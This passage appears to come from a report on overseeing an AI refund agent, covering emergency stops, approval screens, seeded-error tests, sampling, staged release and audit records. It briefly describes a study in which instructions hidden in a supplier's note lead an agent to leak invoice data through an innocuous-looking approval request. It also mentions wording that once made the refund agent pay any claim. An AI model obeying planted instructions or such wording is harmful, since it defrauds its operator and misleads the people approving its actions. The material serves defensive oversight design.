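Much of the harm from a stop falls on honest customers. If the stop trips at 10:31 p.m. and the agent stays off until 6 a.m., about 1,560 ordinary requests worth $94,000 go unanswered. Reviewing them by hand would take 104 hours, nearly four days' work for the retailer's four reviewers, so the agent will have to decide most of them once it is running again. Until then, the retailer should automatically message each customer to confirm that it has received the request and say when to expect an answer. It could also follow the UK rule for banks and cover any charges that the delay causes.

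A narrower stop leaves fewer people waiting. If the excess comes from damage claims, the service can suspend the agent's authority over those alone. It can also keep refunding goods the warehouse has already received, because fixed rules can approve those refunds without the agent. Narrow stops also make sabotage harder, since someone could otherwise halt every refund by sending enough false damage claims.

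### Half-finished refunds and the restart

A stop can catch a refund halfway. The service may have sent $60 to the processor and not yet received a reply, or the agent may have cancelled an order without refunding it. The service should finish recording any payment it has already sent, and start no new ones. Staff then need three lists:

- Refunds that the agent approved but the service hasn't sent. These stay on hold.
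- Payments the service has sent without getting an answer. The service looks up each one at the processor before anyone tries again.
- Cases in which only some of the steps are complete, such as an order that the agent cancelled but didn't refund. A person finishes or reverses them.

Staff should stop the agent before they try to repair it. Knight's team changed the software while it was still trading and spread the fault to seven more servers. The retailer's staff can leave the agent off for an hour while they work out what happened, because by then the main harm is delay.

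The agent must not be able to restart itself, and a timer should not restart it either, because the persuasive wording will still work an hour later. The retailer requires two people to restart it, one who can explain the cause of the stop and a finance manager who is responsible for the money. They confirm that the agent now refuses requests that use the wording, cancel the wrong refunds still on hold, and restart the agent with a lower hourly limit for the first few hours.

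Two people may be hard to find at 3 a.m. on the day after a holiday, when the cause is probably just a busy night. The retailer can let the on-call supervisor raise the level once, up to a maximum the finance manager set in advance, after she reads 20 recent refunds and records what she found. If she has to do this every week, she will probably stop reading the refunds, so the retailer should change the level before then.

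## Designing the human reviews that remain

With the limits, the checker and the automatic stops in place, the retailer's staff have two jobs left. Before any money moves, they decide the exceptions, about 409 a day if the checker works as well on refunds as it did on code. They also check a sample of the agent's decisions afterward to find the steady errors that no automatic stop can detect.

### What the reviewer needs to see

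The refund service should show reviewers the facts they need to judge a claim. Suppose a customer whose account is ten days old asks for a $180 refund on boots with a torn sole, and the service holds the claim because her photograph matches one from an earlier claim. If the reviewer's screen shows only "Refund $180 for damaged boots?", he has no reason to refuse. The retailer's records already contain the account's age and the earlier claim, so the service should show him both.

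| What the screen shows | In this case |
|---|---|
| The action | Pay $180 for one pair of boots to the card used for the order |
| The consequence | She keeps the boots, and her refunds since opening the account reach $290 |
| Evidence for | The courier delivered the boots six days ago, and the photograph shows a torn sole |
| Evidence against | The same photograph came with another account's claim in March |
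| The rule that triggered the review | Refunds over $30 with a warning sign need approval |
| What cannot be undone | The retailer probably can't recover money sent to her card, but could cancel unspent store credit |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a request for a decision include a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options, and the reason the system can't decide. Here the reviewer could pay, refuse, or ask the customer for a second photograph.

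The same guidance calls for a recommendation, but the retailer should leave that out because the purpose of the review is to get a judgment independent of the agent's. People also miss many errors when they check an AI's conclusions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors researchers planted, while objecting to 10% of the correct assessments. These figures don't show whether the experts would have done better without seeing the AI's answer first.

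### Four approval screens compared

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the approval screen matters. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

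The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice cases, each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests refused (of 120) | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 10 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
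| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 12 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 17 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's instructions and described what the pending action would do, given the earlier steps. It linked that description to the events it was based on and left the decision to the volunteer.

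Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers reorganized the same facts. The second drop could be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between people and cases, it was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

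The effect on legitimate requests is also uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 1.7 points fewer approvals, with an interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the reorganized screen, though the interval ran from almost no difference to 11 seconds. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

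Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious. Only 2% of the retailer's refunds are wrong, but the rules and the checker send reviewers only the exceptions, so about 92 of the 409 requests they see each day should be refused. If the retailer's reviewers performed like the volunteers, they would stop about 41 of those 92 with the shortest description and 70 with the best screen. With the best screen, they would also refuse about 45 honest customers instead of 26. The additional wrong refunds stopped would be worth about $1,700 a day, while the additional mistaken refusals would cost about $370 at the $20 each assumed earlier. The best screen is therefore worthwhile, but refused customers need an easy way to object.

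### When the summary is wrong

A one-sentence summary saves reviewers from piecing together what happened, but it also makes them depend on the software that wrote it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the overtrust their screen is meant to prevent. They haven't tested this, because every summary the volunteers saw was correct. In a separate test without volunteers, the software behind the summaries missed seven of 120 violations and couldn't reach a verdict on six more.

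There is some evidence that a screen designed to help reviewers can also make them more confident when they are wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology firm to check answers that an AI agent had found on the web. An improved screen listed the task's requirements and put a green check mark beside each one the agent judged it had met, even when the agent was mistaken. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this screen, compared with 271 on the ordinary one. But they judged only slightly more answers correctly, 77% instead of 73%, and when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, but faster reviews and greater confidence don't prove that reviewers are catching more errors.

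For the boots, the screen should show the two photographs side by side. A green check mark beside "photograph verified" would be worse than no mark. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every statement to evidence the reviewer can open, and showing when evidence is missing. For example, if the warehouse database didn't respond, the screen should show that.

### Approving a rule instead of forty refunds

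Suppose a courier's van floods on Tuesday and 40 customers claim for damaged parcels. Reviewing the claims separately would take two hours and 40 minutes. A supervisor could instead spend 20 minutes confirming the flood with the courier, then approve one rule that covers items on that van until Friday, with a limit of 40 refunds and $2,400 in total. The refund service enforces those limits and still holds any claim with a separate problem, such as a request to use a different card.

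This differs from the Cigna doctors' batch signatures because the supervisor has checked the fact common to all 40 claims. The expiry date also matters, because permissions can otherwise accumulate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) survey 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and warn that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's authority, with no systematic way to narrow it again.

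The rules people write don't necessarily settle what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. Another wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

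The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by about 20 percentage points. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, and no real money was involved. Still, "ask" is a poor rule for the retailer if it only postpones a decision that the supervisor could make now. Yan suggests narrower rules and a countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. The retailer's 12-hour hold already works like a long countdown.

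Approving a whole plan at once suits a single case with several linked steps. For example, the agent might propose to refund half the price of a customer's boots, send a replacement pair and cancel the return label. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they give the customer new boots at half price. Anthropic's users were fairly willing to reject whole plans.

People who help plan an agent's work can still misjudge it, though. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants could edit an assistant's steps before it carried them out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately. In their own studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. As with a single refund, the approval should cover only the exact payments in the plan.

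### How much one person should review

Under the federal rule quoted by ASCT (2012), a professional body for screeners, nobody in a US laboratory may examine more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat that maximum as a target. A supervisor sets each screener's individual limit according to performance and reassesses it at least every six months. In August 2026, New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides over a working day of at least eight hours.

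According to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, slide screeners with heavier workloads are less accurate and miss more abnormal cases. Machines that pick out suspicious areas of a slide improve detection, but laboratories lose that benefit if they use the time saved to screen more slides. The article argues that workload limits should allow for computer work and breaks.

The retailer has been assuming that each reviewer handles 105 refunds a day, which means reading for seven hours without a pause. A ceiling of six hours, or 90 refunds at four minutes each, would be more realistic. Each review would then cost $3.50 instead of $3, and the smallest ordinary refund worth reviewing would rise from $300 to $350. Managers shouldn't rank reviewers by how many cases they clear, or reviewers will treat the ceiling as a target. Once every reviewer has reached the ceiling, the remaining refunds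 wait until the next day.

Airports also limit continuous work. CASRA (2018), a security research center, describes a European rule that people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes before a break of at least ten minutes from that task. Screeners at a checkpoint can change positions, but rotation is harder in a remote screening room. The retailer has no reason to copy the 20-minute limit, because its refund reviewers each read five cases in that time, while screeners in a study CASRA describes had 12 seconds per image, or 100 images in 20 minutes.

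Refund reviewers can rotate among exceptions, sampled refunds and phone calls to customers, which keeps them familiar with normal cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that someone who sees only rare anomalies may forget what ordinary behavior looks like.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

The right ceiling depends on how many errors reviewers catch. The retailer can measure this by placing known wrong cases, called seeded errors, among the real ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results only the examiner knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to use similar tests on the people who review what their automated monitors flag, and report that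 nobody has yet published such a test.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team at a Houston laboratory invented suspects, prepared evidence and submitted it through the police department's normal system. By 2018 the team was aiming for these planted cases to make up 5% of the laboratory's casework. Analysts completed 901 of them between 2015 and 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognized 51 as tests. Unlike the retailer's seeded errors, most of these cases tested whether analysts could get a correct result, so the perfect score does not measure how often people notice someone else's mistake.

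The retailer could insert its seeded errors in four steps:

1. Someone outside the review team copies a real mistake that an earlier check found, and changes the customer and order details.
2. Before the case enters the queue, that person registers it with the refund service, which will refuse to pay it whatever the reviewer decides. The case also uses a test card that can't receive money.
3. The service leaves the case out of refund totals, stock records and customer messages, so that it can't trip an automatic stop or send someone a parcel.
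4. After the reviewer decides, she learns that the case was seeded and sees what was wrong with it.

The retailer should first approve a seeded case deliberately, to confirm that the service blocks the payment.

The number of seeded errors determines how precisely the retailer can measure the catch rate. If the true rate is 50%, 25 seeded errors will usually give a result within about 20 percentage points of it, 100 within ten, and 400 within five. Houston's 5% would mean about 20 seeded errors a day, enough to measure the whole team's catch rate to within about ten points every five days. With eight reviewers, each would see two or three a day, so measuring one person's catch rate that precisely would take about eight working weeks. One day's results would be far too little evidence for firing or promoting a reviewer.

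A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every seeded error, so the retailer must also recheck refusals and count how many were mistaken.

### When the catch rate falls

If reviewers who normally catch half of the seeded errors catch only 45 of the next 100, the drop may be due to chance. If their underlying catch rate hadn't changed, they would catch 41 or fewer less than 5% of the time, so the retailer should investigate a result that low. It might find that the latest seeded errors were harder to catch, that the queue was unusually long, or that most of the misses came late in the shift.

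The remedy depends on the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists options including a new fixed check, clearer criteria, a narrower range of tasks for the agent and more human review. More review is a poor first choice if the reviewers are overloaded. If they keep missing reused photographs, software can compare the images. If they miss more after the fifth hour, the retailer can lower the ceiling. While the cause is unknown, the retailer can reduce the amount the agent may pay without human approval and recheck recent approvals still in the 12-hour hold.

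One of Houston's planted cases led to a change of this kind. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a checked box for fingerprint work, so the laboratory had a third person look for it. A retailer with an electronic form could have the software read the box.

### If reviewers know about the tests

Staff may reasonably resent hidden tests, particularly if managers use the results to punish them. They may also learn to recognize the planted cases. Houston's analysts noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, case numbers too close together and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Refund reviewers might likewise notice that the customers in planted cases never write back.

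Keeping the whole program secret wouldn't solve this, since reviewers would eventually discover it and trust the retailer less. Houston told its analysts about the program and gave them a coffee shop gift card for each planted case they identified. A wrong guess cost them $1. Analysts had to explain what gave the case away, and the quality team used their answers to make later cases more convincing.

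Announcing the tests may distort the results, because people who expect a test may work more carefully. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that accuracy may be inflated when forensic staff know which cases are tests. If reviewers know only that any case might be a test, the extra care at least benefits real refunds. Recognizing a particular test is worse, because it raises the measured catch rate without improving the review of real refunds. The retailer should exclude seeded errors that reviewers recognized as tests and treat the remaining catch rate as somewhat optimistic. It can compare that rate with the results of an unhurried recheck of real approvals, since reviewers can't tell in advance which ones will be rechecked.

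On balance, the retailer should run the program. It needs a catch rate for almost every calculation about its reviewers, and guessing 50% is not much kinder to them than measuring it. It should publish the team's overall results, use individual results for training, and give reviewers some say in how the program works.

### Sampling the agent's decisions

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. To find out how often the agent is wrong, the retailer has people check a random sample of the agent's real decisions. The sample should come from all the refunds the agent proposes to pay, including those that the checker or a reviewer later stopped, because leaving those out would make the agent look more accurate than it is. About nine in ten of the sampled refunds will have been paid without human review.

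Suppose a sample of 300 contains no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, then:

**chance of finding no errors in 300 refunds = (1 − p)³⁰⁰**

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be about 5%. If the retailer checks 300 cases and finds none, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases checked. It works only when the sample contains no errors. One error in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

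Detecting a change, such as the model update that raised the error rate from 2% to 3%, takes more reviews. A sample of 1,400 would contain about 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one. If the retailer investigates whenever it finds 37 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate is still 2%, and detect a rise to 3% about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. At 100 reviews a day, the sample takes 14 days.

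| Rise in error rate | Reviews needed | Time at 100 a day | Cost of the extra errors meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 1,400 | 14 days | $42,000 |
| 2% to 4% | about 400 | 4 days | $24,000 |
| 2% to 5% | about 200 | 2 days | $18,000 |

The costs assume that the retailer pays all the extra wrong refunds. With 200 reviews a day, it could detect the smallest rise within a week, but it would have to pay for those reviews every day, including the many days when nothing had changed.

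This arithmetic also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 refunds shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. A rise in the true rate from 2% to 3% would appear to them as a rise from 1% to 1.5%, which takes about 2,800 reviews, or 28 days, to detect. Reviewers therefore need more time for sampled refunds, perhaps eight minutes each, and the retailer should also add known errors to the sample to measure how many they catch. If they catch 80% of the added errors and find real errors in 2% of refunds, the true rate is about 2.5%.

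### Random cases, unusual cases and refusals

The refund service should choose the sample at random, after the agent has decided. If staff choose, they may take the first 100 refunds each morning and never review any from 10 p.m. They may also choose the ones that look odd, which will make the agent seem worse than it is.

The retailer also checks some unusual refunds in addition to the random sample. It might choose refunds just under $300, refunds to customers with several small credits, or claims of a type the agent has never handled. New York's Wadsworth Center (2016) proposed a similar mixture for cervical smears. Laboratories would re-examine at least 10% of the slides that screeners had read as negative, including random cases and patients at higher risk, and count this work toward each reviewer's daily limit.

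The retailer must keep the two sets of results separate. If it finds two errors in 100 random refunds and ten in 50 unusual ones, the best estimate of the error rate for all refunds is the random sample's 2%, not the combined 8%.

The random sample should include cases that a person has already decided, because that person may have left an error uncorrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated benefit payments in the US food assistance program. When ordinary reviewers also checked cases that the AI hadn't flagged, the program depended less on the AI finding every error. But nobody checked the flagged cases a second time, so any error that the first reviewer failed to correct remained.

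The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided. When Houston's firearms examiners rechecked 40 cases this way, eight led to a consultation because the two examiners had reached different conclusions.

Refusals need a separate sample. Suppose the agent proposes to pay 5,000 requests a day and refuses 400. A daily random sample of 100 decisions would include only seven or eight refusals, so the retailer would need about 40 days to check 300 refusals. If it sampled 20 refusals separately each day, it would need 15 days. When a reviewer finds a mistaken refusal, the retailer should pay the customer without waiting for a complaint.

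| Daily work | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 409 | 4 | 27.3 |
| Seeded errors, in both queues | 20 | about 5 | 1.7 |
| Random sample of proposed refunds | 100 | 8 | 13.3 |
| Random sample of refusals | 20 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Total | 549 | | 45.0 |

With each reviewer limited to six hours a day, the retailer needs eight reviewers a day. That is twice as many as the earlier plan needed for the exceptions alone, but far fewer than the 48 reviewers needed to check every refund. Together, the eight have 48 hours, which leaves three spare hours for unusual refunds on a quiet day and for the backlog on a busy one.

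## Testing, staged release and responsibility

The retailer's plan for eight reviewers and its $300 threshold both depend on an assumed error rate of 2%. The retailer should measure the actual rate before the agent pays anyone without approval. It can do this in stages, starting with tests that put no money at risk.

### Replaying past cases

The retailer gives the agent 600 refund requests that staff have already handled, using a copy of its systems that can't send payments, and compares the agent's decisions with the correct ones. Because the staff's original decisions include mistakes, an experienced employee first has to work out the correct ones, which takes 80 hours at eight minutes per request. If Michigan had tested its fraud software against its investigators' past findings, software that averaged wages over a whole quarter would have scored well.

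When tested on past requests, the agent must see the records as they stood when the customer wrote. An order record from last March now shows whether the shop paid the refund, and an agent that can read that outcome will appear to judge refunds better than it does.

Old cases can't fully test a conversation either. If the agent asks for a second photograph and the clerk never did, the file contains no reply. The retailer can have another AI model play the customer, though the simulated customer may be more patient than a real one.

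Testing an agent only on ordinary requests misses many faults. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, recommend also testing cases at the edge of the agent's authority, attempts to make it break a rule, failed databases, conflicting records and slow handoffs to people. For the refund agent, these tests could include a $310 claim, the wording that once got it to refund anything, and a courier lookup that times out. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, suggest periodically repeating realistic and adversarial tests for any agent with significant authority.

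### Running beside the staff

Next, the agent receives live requests and records what it would do, while staff still decide on refunds and pay them. The agent has no credentials for the refund service at this stage. Staff shouldn't see its proposals, or they may copy them.

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from COSO, the US body behind a widely used internal control framework, includes similar trials. In one example, a company retrains a model that monitors expenses. People then test the new version side by side with the old one, and both the control's owner and its reviewers must sign off before the change goes live.

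Suppose the refund agent shadows 500 requests a day. If it gets 2% wrong and staff get a different 2% wrong, they will disagree on about 20, which an experienced employee can settle in under three hours. She should also recheck some cases on which they agree, since a vague policy can lead both to the same mistake. The trial also shows how many cases the agent would send to reviewers, which the retailer needs to know before deciding how many reviewers to employ.

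### Small refunds first

The agent can now start paying refunds, within limits that keep its mistakes cheap. The retailer sets those limits with the formula for when a review saves more than it costs. If a review costs $3 and catches half of errors, letting the agent pay $30 refunds without review costs less as long as fewer than 20% of them are wrong. That threshold falls to 6% for $100 refunds and 2% for $300 refunds.

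| Largest unattended refund | Most the agent may pay in a day | Error ceiling | Result needed before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $3,000 | 20% | At most 6 errors in 60 checked cases |
| $100 | $30,000 | 6% | At most 6 errors in 200 |
| $300 | $360,000 | 2% | At most 6 errors in 600 |

Each result gives the retailer at least 95% confidence that the true error rate is below the ceiling. An error rate near 20% is high, but the daily limit keeps the loss small in the first stage. During this stage, the agent pays in store credit, or by card after a hold of 24 hours instead of the usual 12. At an average of $20 per payment, it can make 150 payments a day, and two reviewers can check them all and cancel most of the wrong ones.

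The retailer should check the agent on refunds of the size it would newly control, because an agent that is reliable on refunds for socks may be less reliable on refunds for more expensive items, such as coats. Before raising the limit from $30 to $100, the retailer examines the agent's proposals for refunds between those amounts, which people still approve.

An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong will still fail the last test about four times in ten. After a failure, the retailer should check more cases and judge them together with the original ones, because drawing new samples until one passes would eventually let through an agent that makes too many errors.

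Narrowing the agent's authority should take less evidence than widening it. If the daily sample suggests that errors have risen, the retailer can move the agent back a stage that afternoon and investigate afterward. Some failures should count even when the average is good. Hsu and colleagues call minimum requirements of this kind "floors" and want firms to set them before testing begins. A single unapproved refund above the limit should send the agent back to running beside the staff, because it means the refund service has failed.

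### Six measures to watch

The retailer keeps measuring after release. The levels in this table are invented, like its other figures.

| Measure | Where it comes from | When to narrow the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Random sample of the refunds it proposes | A clear rise above 2% |
| Wrong refusals | Separate sample of refusals | Above 5% |
| Catch rates of reviewers and the checker | Seeded errors | A clear fall from the usual rate |
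| Money recovered | Share of wrong payments found that the retailer cancels or gets back | Below 50% |
| Time to stop | Monthly drill, from the alert to the last payment sent | Over 10 minutes |
| Escalation backlog | Age of the oldest case waiting for a person | Over one working day |

Improving one of these measures can make another worse. The agent will make fewer wrong refunds if it refuses more people, and reviewers can clear a backlog by reading less. Hsu and colleagues therefore report the measures separately instead of combining them into one score.

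Hsu and colleagues also propose classifying an agent by what its reviewers do in practice. If a firm requires human approval for every action but its logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent would count as one that works alone and asks for help only when it is unsure.

Most firms may not know their time to stop until they need to stop an agent. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, whose organizations had experienced an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the previous year. The executives reported that 17% of the incidents took more than four hours to contain. IBM sells technology for running AI in businesses, and it counted any unintended event that a person had to correct as an incident. In four hours, though, the loophole would cost the retailer $144,000 if nothing else limited the loss.

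### Testing again after a change

A good test result applies only to the version the retailer tested. Hsu and colleagues say a test covers the model, its instructions, tools, credentials and even its accountable owner. Some changes void the result, while others need only a partial retest. COSO wants the new evaluation done before a change affects operations, even when a supplier makes the change.

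In one of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find clauses in scanned contracts, and an update to the supplier's text-recognition software made the AI less accurate. Quarterly monitoring detected the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. A test before the update would have found the problem sooner, so the retailer should ask its supplier not to change the model until the retailer has tested the new version.

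These tests take little work because someone has already worked out the answers to the 600 replayed cases. For a small change to the instructions, an overnight replay may be enough. For a new model, the retailer should also run the agent beside the staff for a few days and then restore its limits in stages. If the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, it has to correct the answers before running the replay, or the agent will lose points for following the new policy.

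When an agent gets a new tool, replaying old cases is not enough to test it. An agent that gains the power to extend memberships has a new way to give away money, and none of the old cases involves it. The MongoDB executive similarly writes in The Business Times that banks will need to check whether their escalation points still fit as agents take on new tasks.

The business can also change while the agent stays the same. In another COSO example, an AI process estimated a company's unpaid expenses from past invoices. It missed a monthly expense after a supplier switched to quarterly billing, and staff noticed only at the end of the month.

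### What τ-bench measures

A retailer choosing a model will probably come across *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it at Sierra, an AI agent company. One AI model plays a customer, and the agent has to help while following a written policy and using the shop's software.

The retail part has 115 tasks in an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026). Customers cancel orders, return or exchange goods, change addresses and ask for information. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records.

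*Counsel* (2026) explains that at the end of the conversation, software compares the shop's database with the correct result and checks whether the agent gave the customer any required information. This makes grading objective, but an agent that never checks eligibility can still pass if the customer happens to be eligible.

Scores have risen quickly. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that even leading agents, such as those using GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On 20 August 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 91.9%, in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a ranking compiled from public results.

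The latest version, τ³-bench, has a lower top score, but LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* listed only four models in June 2026, too few to show what the best current agents can do. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro led with 72.9%. Developers supplied all four scores themselves, and nobody had verified them.

Even scores on the same version can be hard to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks the scores, warns that developers use different instructions, tool descriptions and numbers of attempts. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists a score of 87.1% on the retail tasks for Meta's Muse Glimmer, but Meta ran that test itself, used 110 tasks and averaged four runs. The same page also ranks results from different versions of the benchmark in one list.

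### Eight tries in a row

AI agents can handle the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that eight tries all succeed is:

**0.98⁸ = 0.85, or about 85%**

This assumes that the tries are independent and that every task is equally hard. If 98 tasks in 100 always succeed and the other two always fail, the average success rate is still 98%, but the agent succeeds eight times in a row on 98% of tasks. Real agents usually fall between these two cases.

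Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* tries at the same task. If it makes *n* tries and succeeds in *c* of them, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* tries that contain no failure:

**pass^k for one task = (ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (ways to choose *k* of the *n* tries)**

An agent that succeeds in nine of ten tries at a task has a pass^8 of 20%, because most groups of eight tries include the failure. The benchmark averages pass^8 over all tasks. The agents that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 scored below 25% on pass^8 in retail. An agent with a 91.9% success rate would score about 51% if all the tasks were equally hard.

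The retailer's response should depend on how the agent's errors are distributed. If the agent always misjudges one kind of claim, staff can identify it and fix the instructions. If its errors are scattered, a dishonest customer can keep trying the same false claim. An agent that correctly refuses a false claim 98% of the time has a 15% chance of paying it at least once in eight separate attempts. The refund service should therefore link repeated claims for the same item and send the second one to a person.

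The retailer can measure this by running each of its 600 replayed cases eight times. That makes 4,800 decisions, slightly fewer than the agent normally makes in a day.

### Why a benchmark can't set the $300 limit

The formula for the limit uses the probability that the agent will pay a refund it shouldn't. A failed τ-bench task could be a wrong payment, but it could also be an address the agent forgot to change. If the retailer counted every failure as a wrong payment anyway, a score of 91.9% would give a limit of about $74, and 72.9% would give about $22. Neither limit accounts for how often this retailer's customers falsely claim that their shoes were torn.

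A benchmark also tests the agent under another shop's policy and without the retailer's refund service, checker or reviewers. A weak agent with strict limits can cost the retailer less than a strong agent without them.

Agents are also sometimes given test questions in advance. In December 2025 *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, removed one agent's results because the agent's built-in examples contained questions from the test. The university's newer *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses a corrected set of tasks and scores consistency, predictability, robustness and safety separately from accuracy.

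Hsu and colleagues accept that a strong benchmark result could reduce how much testing a firm has to do, but not that it can replace tests of the firm's own system. Several of them work at MLCommons, a non-profit that would benefit if firms adopted the tests they propose, but their reasoning applies well to refunds. A retailer can use τ-bench to decide which two or three models to try.

### A record for every unattended refund

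When the supervisor approved a refund, the shop could later ask her what she had seen. An agent can produce a sensible explanation for a decision it reached some other way, so the retailer has to save the facts at the time. For the damaged $60 shoes, the record would contain:

| Part of the record | In this case |
|---|---|
| Request | Claim 4471, one pair of shoes, $60 to the original card, with the customer's message and photograph |
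| Evidence | Delivery date, amount paid, earlier refunds and running totals, as the refund service read them |
| Versions | Returns policy 12, plus the model and instructions that the agent and the checker used |
| Decision | The agent proposed payment, all five checks passed, the checker allowed it, and no person approved it |
| Execution result | Held for the usual 12 hours, checked again, sent once, and confirmed by the processor |

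The refund service writes this record where the agent can't edit it. It saves everything except the result before it contacts the processor, so that a record exists even if the connection drops. It also copies the evidence instead of linking to it, because the order record will change.

COSO recommends full audit trails for transactions that software posts unattended. It lists prompts, outputs, sources and model versions among the useful information to record, in proportion to the importance of the process. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, also suggests in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms could store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

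The retailer can also use these records to find everyone affected by a fault. Suppose policy 13 was in use for six days and wrongly counted the 30-day window from the order date. Staff can list every refusal under policy 13, have software recalculate the dates, and pay the customers who qualified.

### Who answers for the agent

One named person should own the agent's authority. COSO wants this owner to have the power to make changes as well as responsibility for the results, but two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers in IBM's survey said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

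At the retailer, the owner could be the head of customer service. She decides which refunds the agent may pay, but the finance manager must agree before any limit rises. Engineers write the agent's instructions but can't approve their own changes. COSO recommends the same separation between the people who configure an AI system and those who approve its output. Anyone on the refund desk can still stop the agent, and restarting it still takes two people.

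The head of customer service has a reason to favor generous refunds, since they make customers happy. The retailer should charge the agent's wrong refunds to her budget and report its wrong refusals alongside them, so that she can't cut wrong refunds by letting wrong refusals rise unnoticed.

Her team also corrects individual mistakes. If the agent wrongly refused a claim, the team pays it and covers any costs the mistake caused. If the agent paid a false claim, the team cancels what it can, asks for the rest back and sends that customer's future claims to a person. When an honest customer receives $60 because the agent misread the policy, the retailer should usually let her keep it, since recovering the money would take staff time and annoy someone who did nothing wrong. The team then adds each confirmed mistake to the replayed cases, so the next version of the agent has to handle that case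 correctly.

### Financial reporting in the United States

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the US to assess each year whether their internal control over financial reporting works. Many larger companies must also get an opinion from their auditor. These controls are meant to keep the accounts reliable, and the retailer's refunds of about $110 million a year are large enough to affect the accounts.

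These duties don't require a person to approve each refund. US securities law requires reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization, which may be general or specific. A supervisor's approval of one refund is specific authorization, while a written rule that lets the agent pay refunds of up to $300 looks like general authorization if the refund service enforces the rule.

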